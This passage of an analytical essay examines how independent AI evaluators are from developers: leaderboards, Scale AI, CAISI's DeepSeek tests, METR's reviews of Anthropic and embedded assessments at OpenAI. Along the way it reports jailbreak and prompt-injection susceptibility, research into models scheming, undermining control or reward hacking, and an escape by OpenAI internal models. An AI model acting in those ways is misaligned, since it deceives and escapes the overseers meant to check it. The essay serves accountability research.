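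The Arena's operators replied that any developer could test models before release, that this helped developers find the version people preferred, and that the Arena kept collecting new votes once a model was public. They also disputed some of the paper's figures. New votes do gradually correct a lucky start, but they don't correct for a developer's greater knowledge of what Arena visitors like, and they come too late to affect the headlines on launch day. The critics had an interest too, since Singh and several co-authors worked at Cohere, which builds models that compete on the Arena.

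Llama 4's rank on the Arena depended heavily on which version was tested. Meta advertised second place for an experimental version tuned for conversation. When the Arena's operators added the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd. Here too, the evaluator and method were the same, and most of the misleading impression came from Meta using one model's score to promote the launch of another.

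The Arena began as a university research project and became a company in 2025. It raised $100 million that May and began selling evaluations to AI developers in September. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Its visitors have no stake in who wins, but the company now earns money from the developers it ranks, and it decides which models visitors see and how often. The paper's data predate the paid service, so they can't show whether paying customers get better treatment.

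### Companies that sell training data and rank models

Scale AI sells developers human-written training examples and also runs leaderboards that rank their models, using expert raters and private questions that developers cannot easily train on. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* points out that OpenAI and Cohere were customers of Scale while it was ranking their models. In June 2025 Meta, another developer, bought 49% of the company for about $14 billion.

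The essay focuses more on a bias that could arise even if such a firm is scrupulous. Raters who write training examples come to prefer a certain kind of answer, and a model trained on those examples learns to produce it. If the same raters then judge the model, it has an unintended advantage.

An experiment in the essay imitated two such firms, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of human staff. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two trained models on 805 new questions. GPT-4o chose the model trained on its own answers in 50.7% of cases, but Claude chose that model in only 39.1%, so the winner depended on the judge. GPT-4o and Claude had almost the same Arena rating, so a difference in general ability probably doesn't explain the result.

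This is decent evidence that the mechanism can work, but language models' known preference for familiar text could explain the whole effect. Human experts vary more than language models and may not pass on such a recognisable style. A direct test would compare how Scale's raters and unconnected experts rank models trained with and without Scale's data.

The essay recommends that evaluators publicly disclose their financial ties to developers, and that firms separate the staff who sell data from the staff who evaluate, as banks do with departments whose interests conflict. This separation would help reduce the influence of shared taste as well as money, provided the two groups of raters also receive different training.

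### Subjects that developers leave out

Developers' and outsiders' scores can be compared only on subjects that both have tested. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked at which subjects each side covers, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and working conditions. They examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 183 later sources, mostly from outsiders, and interviewed developers' staff.

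Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Academic researchers, nonprofits and other outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more widely and more rigorously. But they could not fill every gap, because only the developer knows where its training data came from, how much energy training used, or how it treats the people who label its data. In the interviews, developers' staff said these disclosures often got low priority unless they helped sell the product or regulation required them.

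These findings concern what developers publish, and some may run tests that they don't publish. Still, the interviews support commercial priorities as a cause, which score comparisons can rarely do. Outside evaluators also have gaps. As Adan and colleagues note, Reuel and colleagues found that people from the Global South were consistently underrepresented among evaluators, so developers and outsiders could both miss a harm that mainly affects users there.

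### A government evaluator with interests of its own

Governments don't need a developer's repeat business, but they may want a particular country's industry to win. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government told the department to have CAISI study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points.

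That September, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American models. The best American model did better than DeepSeek's on almost every benchmark. With a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they processed. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted.

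Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, replied in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that the evaluation was political. He objected that it contained no evidence of spyware, hidden back doors or stolen data, and that people can run DeepSeek's models on their own computers without sending anything to China. This is a fair answer to the claim that using the models is inherently dangerous, but it doesn't address the finding that they were easier to misuse and hijack, which applies wherever the models run.

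Anyone can download the DeepSeek models that CAISI tested, so critics can repeat the security tests. A slightly different prompt or setting would not easily explain a gap as large as 94% to 8%. CAISI's choice of questions is harder to correct for. CAISI tested all seven models for Chinese government narratives but not for American government narratives. The fourfold difference may be accurate, but a buyer in a third country cannot use it to judge which models are more politically neutral.

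## Case reports of commissioned and embedded assessments

Anyone can repeat a security test on a downloadable model, but outsiders can study how a developer uses its most advanced models internally only with the developer's permission. Anthropic gave METR this kind of access several times in 2026. METR published its criticisms and many of the terms it worked under, which makes this an unusually well-documented case of an evaluator disagreeing with a developer that controls its access.

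*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes METR as a nonprofit funded by donations. METR accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it accepts access and free use of their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with the developer. It wrote the other three without any company's involvement, and all three concerned the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. If Anthropic or OpenAI withdrew access, METR would lose much of what it studies.

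### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Such automation could greatly speed up dangerous research, including the development of more powerful AI. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule out its ability to automate research. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees. The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

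METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found several faults with the survey. The lowest answer that employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Even if every employee had chosen "unlikely", their average estimate could have been anywhere from zero to nearly 50%, which is a poor basis for calling a risk very low. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

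The wording may also have nudged employees towards reassuring answers. The survey opened with a statement that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording and the small number of respondents minor problems. It was more concerned about whether employees could judge the matter at all, because its own randomised trials had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how much AI affects their work.

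Five of the 16 employees initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they either had a different threshold in mind or, on reflection, rated the model's abilities lower. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But following up only the worrying answers can correct mistakes in only one direction, because an employee who had chosen "unlikely" after misreading the threshold would not have had the same chance to reconsider.

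One of the five participants never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, but Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR called the published summary inaccurate. It had learned about the missing answer from its correspondence with Anthropic, and a reader of the risk report could not have discovered the error.

METR also found gaps in the argument built on the survey. Anthropic assumed that AI would automate AI research before other fields, so it treated AI research as an early warning for them. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, and said it lacked the expertise in weapons and cybersecurity to investigate the point deeply. It also objected that AI could be dangerous well before it automated research completely. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed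 the results, progress could speed up enormously even if people still chose the direction.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report. It based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

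That second reason was not available to Anthropic in February. METR's agreement in May therefore supports the claim that the model was safe, but it does not show that Anthropic had good grounds when it made that claim. A count of verdicts would show the two organisations agreeing but leave out METR's warning that the same kind of survey could give false reassurance about a more capable model.

### Why METR published two versions

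METR began the review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered two versions on 27 April. The original version assesses the risk report as it stood that day, and the updated version assesses the report as METR expected it to read after Anthropic made corrections in response.

The updated version drops two criticisms. One is the miscounted answer, which METR had rated a significant issue. The other is a minor complaint that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools. The omission slightly overstated the result, because employees who doubt that a model could replace a researcher after modest improvements may not doubt it after large ones. Nothing else of substance changed, and METR's conclusion stayed the same.

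METR recommends that readers use the original, and promised another update if Anthropic's actual corrections differed enough to affect its opinion. In March, METR (2026) had similarly published two versions of its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

Publishing both versions preserves a record of the disagreement. A developer that corrects a mistake after seeing a draft improves its report but also removes the evidence of the mistake. Someone who read only the summary of the updated review would learn that METR had no complaints about how Anthropic presented its evidence. Raters who keep their original scores after adjudication also preserve a record of their disagreement for readers.

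Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a confidentiality agreement, mainly to redact sensitive information, but redacted nothing. It could also have vetoed publication, a power METR wants to remove from future arrangements. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so if it had vetoed publication, the text's absence would have been noticeable.

Even without redactions, readers could not see all the evidence, because Anthropic's risk report relied heavily on internal material that it only summarised. METR did not assess whether the company was right to leave the rest out.

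### Four developers and their private reports

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in the same month. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each allowed it to test internal models and read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The report examined whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to deliberately cause harm.

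METR first wrote a private report for each company, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's announcement. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but had no editorial control over it. The law firm that advised METR on the agreements describes the project as a pilot (Neal & Leroy, 2026).

These terms were better than those of the review of Anthropic's survey in one important respect, because no company could veto the report. But a company that controls the evidence can still limit what an evaluator can argue. METR could call a company's safeguard weak without permission, but it might need permission to describe the weakness. Without that description, readers would have to take METR's word for it.

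Working with four developers at once may also have made METR less dependent on any one of them, because pulling out of a joint project would have been more conspicuous than quietly declining a separate review. Participation was still voluntary, and xAI, which has given METR access for other work, was not among the four.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic also invited METR to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

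METR got more access than it had expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received the chance to try unreleased models itself. In mid-October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The update also set out criteria for independence, including that an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates.

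METR took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing data. METR therefore probably used Anthropic's own models to analyse some of the evidence about Anthropic. This is a less obvious form of dependence than a fee, and it would be a bigger concern if METR had used a model to decide the result.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applied to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and easily graded results. It drew partly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

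| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models to include or assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of METR's alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, and the lowest of them shows hardly any acceleration. METR said the figure may be lower with all developers included because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

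The benchmark data alone are therefore weaker evidence of a doubling than the central figure suggests. METR's overall judgement also rested on internal evidence that readers cannot see.

Most of METR's team accepted the central estimate, but some did not. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. Anthropic's employees had no consensus on AI's share either. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls very little weight, consistent with its criticism of the earlier survey. Even if the employees were right about their own speed, the time it takes to train models could still limit the company's overall progress.

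### Whether the result was unwelcome

In older fields, a finding that hurts the client is usually more credible than one that helps it. That rule is hard to apply to METR's central estimate because it is not obvious which result Anthropic wanted. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry in September to slow down, and evidence of rapid acceleration supported that call. Chan and Huamani note that the company was also preparing to go public. Investors might welcome faster progress or fear the regulation it could bring.

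Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration. If so, the estimate at least did not confirm what the evaluators already believed.

METR's criticism of how Anthropic described the acceleration is easier to interpret. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

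Anthropic's public wording was literally consistent with its central estimate, but it gave readers a more confident picture than the company had internally. An outsider could not have noticed the difference, and Anthropic had little to gain from METR pointing it out.

### The early warning threshold

METR reviewed the same August report in a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

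These two judgements are compatible, because a company can set a warning threshold well below the level at which it expects a catastrophe. The dispute still matters, since the threshold gives early warning only if the company recognises when it has crossed the threshold. By using the word "plausible", METR also made a much weaker claim than that Anthropic was wrong.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who described the assessment as the work of some of her colleagues, was blunter. She wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She was writing in November and had seen the new assessment, whereas the review concerned the models of mid-July, so her stronger claim may reflect later evidence rather than disagreement within METR.

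According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. METR instead did its review as part of the assessment to which Anthropic had invited it. If the trust had requested the review, the company's managers would have been less involved in choosing the reviewer.

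### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from both documents. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with the disclosure that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions.

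Anthropic said it had aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and warned that readers would have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

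For example, METR reported that it had seen no bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Readers therefore cannot check it, though the question matters a great deal to anyone trying to predict what happens next.

Seeing the missing evidence might not settle the matter. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret it. That makes the redactions more of a problem, because other experts might reasonably have reached different conclusions from the evidence.

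Cotra (2026) had raised this concern weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a post written in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that the study of how people might lose control of AI is too immature for outsiders to rely on evaluators' opaque judgement. The field has no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an evaluator could verify. An accountant's signature is useful to people who haven't seen the client's ledgers partly because accountants share rules about how to read them, but METR's readers have no such rules to rely on.

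A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. White called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing, and said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, arguing that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent the company from sharing it with the committee in confidence. Byrne asked for a copy by 11 December.

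Confidential disclosure could answer the objection about competitors and provide a second check on METR's judgement. Anthropic's own agreement with that judgement is a much weaker check, because METR based its estimate on data the company supplied.

### OpenAI's first embedded assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI had selected the four organisations and would control what they could see, under protocols that also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

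In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes its plan for the larger of the two pilots whose details an evaluator has announced. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. The team will look at whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice.

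OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. It resembles METR's right to disclose redactions and has the same weakness, since readers may learn that an evaluator was unable to see something but not what it was.

Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on several studies, including one that tested OpenAI's training against scheming. That experience should help the team know where to look for problems, but under the accountants' code such a close relationship would count as a familiarity threat. Apollo also offers a monitoring product for AI agents, so it has some interest in the opposite result, a finding that models need more monitoring, though the two interests do not necessarily cancel out.

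*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will work on site to examine OpenAI's evaluations rather than its models. They will review how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). This approach could reveal blind spots that simply repeating the company's tests would miss.

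In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access. AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but praised the choice of evaluators and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to let them in.

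The criticism concerns the terms, and it is too early to judge the results. Even Transluce's six-week pilot, announced on 13 November, could not have run in full before late December. How OpenAI handles an unwelcome finding will be better evidence of these evaluators' independence than the announcements are.

### Assessments that stay unseen

METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report in May and was working inside the company by August. This shows that an evaluator can criticise a developer in public and be invited back, which is evidence against the view that commissioned evaluations are always worthless. However, a case involving one evaluator and one developer cannot show how often this happens.

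| Assessment | Who gave access | Developer's power over the text | Public disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February report | Anthropic | Could redact or veto, and did neither | Evidence inadequate, though the risk was very low |
| Frontier Risk Report | Four developers | Could withhold non-public evidence | Company-specific reports are private |
| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic | Anthropic | Could redact, and removed most of the key evidence | "Roughly two" more informative than "not yet" two |
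| Review of Anthropic's August report | Anthropic | Could redact non-public information | Models may have crossed the warning threshold |
| OpenAI's embedded pilots | OpenAI | Apollo may explain its terms and limits | Too early |

In both reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR criticised the company's evidence or its reading of a threshold but accepted its conclusion about the level of risk. The simplest explanation is that the risk was low, but the same pattern would appear if evaluators found it easier to criticise a company's reasoning than to call its model dangerous, or if developers avoided inviting reviews they expected to go badly.

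Readers cannot use published reports to distinguish between these explanations, because any reports that a developer blocked are missing. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews, six of them critical, and the developer blocks four of the critical ones. Readers then see six reviews, two of them critical. They may reasonably conclude that the developer tolerates criticism, but they will believe that two-thirds of its reviews were favourable when the true figure was 40%.

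A developer can influence the record less visibly by changing a draft. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. If an evaluator softens or omits something because it expects the developer to object, readers cannot tell from the finished text.

In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. The company was welcoming another outside evaluator at the time, but no report from the institute exists to show whether the two would have agreed.

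## Contracts, standards and laws on evaluator independence

Readers cannot tell from published reports what a developer blocked, but a contract can show whether it had the power to block anything. Contracts, standards and laws are better evidence of what developers and evaluators may or must do than of what they do in practice. Anthropic, for example, could have vetoed METR's review of its February risk report but did not.

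### OpenAI's contracts with outside evaluators

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with organisations that test its models before release. An evaluator may use its results for non-commercial research and publication, provided that it does not reveal OpenAI's confidential information without written permission and that OpenAI approves the text in writing before publication.

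The definition of confidential information covers unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the evaluator discovers by using them. It also applies to individual versions and snapshots of a model. OpenAI gives some evaluators early versions, and if it then releases a later one, findings about the early version could stay confidential while customers use the released model.

Another excerpt makes the evaluator's own work confidential, along with the terms of the contract. A third, less restrictive excerpt ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial work on models that are already public. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and they appear to come from different kinds of agreement, so some evaluators may have signed stricter terms than others.

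OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the result. The company says it pays evaluators because they need stable funding, and reviews their reports before publication to protect confidential information and catch factual errors. It lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such a review.

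The approval clause goes further than these sensible reasons require. As published, it does not restrict OpenAI to objections about secrecy or accuracy, so the company could reject a report simply because it was embarrassing. The narrow redaction right that Charnock and colleagues propose would protect secrets without giving the developer a veto. The developer could still point out factual errors and leave the evaluator to correct them. The three published reports show only that OpenAI approves some work. METR still needed OpenAI's approval in June 2026 for the report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

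Paying an evaluator the same fee whatever the result removes the most direct incentive to report a favorable one, but the evaluator may still hope for another contract, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat probably did.

OpenAI handled one disagreement with outsiders more openly. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, it trained them to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with them. Few outsiders could have repeated such an expensive experiment, so OpenAI asked them to review its methods instead. It then recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. OpenAI wrote this record itself, but readers can at least see where the reviewers disagreed with it and judge its reasons.

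### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1 for independent third-party evaluations. It includes a checklist, which METR completed for its Frontier Risk Report. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes the standard's main clauses on conflicts of interest and argues that they are full of loopholes.

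AEF-1's clause on control requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This rules out an evaluator controlled by the developer, but not one controlled by a rival. Another clause requires the evaluator to disclose any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI.

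Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The worry would also be unusual, because a rival's money might make an evaluator too harsh. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their guidelines. A member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

On employment, the checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. Someone who left the developer last month, recently finished consulting for it or is about to join it can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman gives an example of each:

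- During METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its safety report on GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- A former OpenAI employee joined METR and contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI.

Conflict-of-interest policies elsewhere usually look back several years. The scientific journal *PNAS*, for example, asks about the previous 48 months.

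The job talks are the most serious of these cases, because a future employer can reward a friendly evaluator far more generously than any fee. But Bak-Coleman's evidence for them is METR's own report, which disclosed them even though the checklist did not ask about them. An evaluator that wanted to hide such talks could complete the same checklist without lying.

The standard also has a general requirement that evaluators disclose potential conflicts of interest, which leaves them to decide what counts as one. Bak-Coleman tests this with a hypothetical case. A man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and founds an evaluation organisation with money from the company's investor. While he is evaluating the company, it offers him a job. He also fears that he would lose any future access to the company if his report were critical. According to Bak-Coleman,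 none of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of this.

A longer checklist could cover the sister, the investor and the job offer, but it could not remove the fear of losing access. Every evaluator that depends on a developer's permission has that fear, so readers learn nothing new when one discloses it.

Adan and colleagues used AEF-1 in their study of evaluation projects, but contract terms were secret, so they had to infer evaluators' access and independence from public information.

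### The Forum's letter on embedded evaluators

On 18 September 2026, shortly after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, the Forum published an open letter. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and sets five conditions:

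1. Evaluators should have full editorial control. AI developers should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings.
2. Each developer should admit several evaluation organisations and encourage them to publish how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's employees.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the company's board without going through its managers.
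4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should be secure enough to survive a dispute.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to customers' sensitive data.

OpenAI's 2025 contract terms would fail the first condition, because an evaluator that needs the developer's approval to publish lacks full editorial control. The condition on other business could also exclude many large firms. On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation. A firm like Accenture could meet the condition only if its other business with AI developers were small.

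The second condition matters most for interpreting disagreement. A developer that combines several reports into one summary can make its evaluators look unanimous. If each evaluator can explain where it differs, readers learn which conclusions depend on who did the work. But the letter asks for several organisations "across a range of priority risk areas", which a developer could satisfy by giving each evaluator a different area, leaving them almost nothing to disagree about. Readers would learn more if at least two evaluators studied the same important question separately.

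The letter would let developers redact information for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. This is much narrower than a right to approve the whole text. It might still have allowed the redactions at Anthropic, since the company said it was protecting information that could help its competitors, but the redactions would have needed an end date and Anthropic would have had to show that the interest was critical.

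Many signatories run or work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, although they signed in a personal capacity. They stand to gain if developers have to admit more evaluators on better terms. But the letter's conflict-of-interest conditions would also restrict these organisations, which makes the letter somewhat more convincing than a simple request for access.

### Shared funders and METR's own test

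The letter's first condition also prompted the objection that the Forum's members are not independent themselves. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a network in which billionaires invest in AI companies and donate to charities that fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of one member organisation advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, then directed an AI programme at a charitable funder. A METR board member was once a founding adviser to Transluce.

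Bak-Coleman asks how readers would react if oil companies' investors funded the charities that paid for environmental inspectors. Some donors who fund AI evaluation have transferred their shares to charitable vehicles, and some former employees of AI companies have sold theirs. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to raise these points and replies that the funding structure is a problem regardless of what any individual has done.

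The essay supports this with a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. Staff should write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the person with the conflict contributed to the assessment, then ask whether publishing all this would leave a reasonable outsider with "materially less trust in the assessment". This closely resembles the accountants' test of independence in appearance. It is a good test because it makes staff describe the conflict in words a stranger could read. Its weakness is that METR has to imagine the stranger's reaction, and people in a small field may misjudge how their connections look from outside.

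METR wrote the test for staff who work on an assessment, while Bak-Coleman applies it to donors and whole organisations. This extension is reasonable because a funder can influence which questions an evaluator asks. The essay shows that the ties exist, but it doesn't show that they have changed any finding. Bak-Coleman made the essay's network charts with extensive help from AI and invites corrections.

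The direction of any bias is unclear too. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer a reassuring report, but a charity that exists because its founders fear an AI catastrophe might prefer an alarming one. Both interests can be present in the same funding. Kalkar and colleagues call for evaluators to be neutral with respect to both. They accept that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but think political and ideological conflicts need more research because they are harder to identify.

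Whatever the direction, a shared donor makes agreement among evaluators weaker evidence, as other shared ties do.

In response to the first essay, people involved in the Forum's work pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. The standard answers some questions about contracts and shareholdings, but Bak-Coleman objects that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

### Remedies and their costs

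Each of the common remedies addresses a different threat to independence.

| Remedy | Main threat it addresses | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hidden conflicts | The conflict remains |
| Recusal and cooling-off periods | Shares, recent jobs and job offers | Fewer qualified people |
| Rotation | Familiarity with the developer | Each new evaluator has to learn the systems |
| Company funding without choice of evaluator | Hope of repeat business | New laws and institutions |
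| Licensed verification organisations | Incompetent or careless evaluators | Few agreed standards to test them against |
| Mandatory insurance | Lenient assessment of risk | Insurers cannot cover the largest losses |
| Government evaluators | Dependence on developers | Political interests, limits on pay |
| Legal protection for outside researchers | Intimidation | May also protect careless work |

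Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends using medical journals' standard disclosure forms and reporting all support, including free access to a company's models. Researchers should also state who had the final say over the design, analysis and publication of a study. Readers would then know about any veto a company held as well as any payment it made. But they would still have to guess how much a conflict of interest affected the result, and the evaluators may not know either.

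Recusal removes the person with the conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues also propose borrowing a rule from American auditing law, which bars auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. Under that rule, an AI evaluator could not be paid to fix the problems it found. Charnock and colleagues mention cooling-off periods in evaluators' contracts as a way to protect developers' secrets. A ban on joining the developer for a year or two after an assessment would also make evaluators less likely to discuss jobs with the developer during the assessment.

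These rules shrink an already small pool of experts. In December 2026, a four-year look-back like the one at *PNAS* reaches almost to the release of ChatGPT. Excluding people on that basis would rule out nearly everyone who has worked at a leading developer since then, including many of the people who best understand how these companies train and monitor their models. A shorter ban, with disclosure of older ties, would probably be a better compromise.

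Rotation limits how long an evaluator can stay with one developer, which prevents cosy relationships but loses knowledge of the developer's systems. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, partly because evaluators who already know a company's systems can investigate an incident faster. When METR and Redwood Research investigated an escape by OpenAI's internal models in the summer of 2026, they had six days on site, could not query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Rotating individual staff but keeping the same organisation would preserve some of the knowledge. Rotation alone is also a weak safeguard, since Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were filing false reports.

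#### Paying without choosing

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a common fund. A separate administrator would assign each evaluation under published rules, choosing by rotation or open competition when several evaluators qualified. A developer could object to an evaluator for a documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but could not choose its own. The evaluator would submit a plan in advance and be paid at agreed milestones, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

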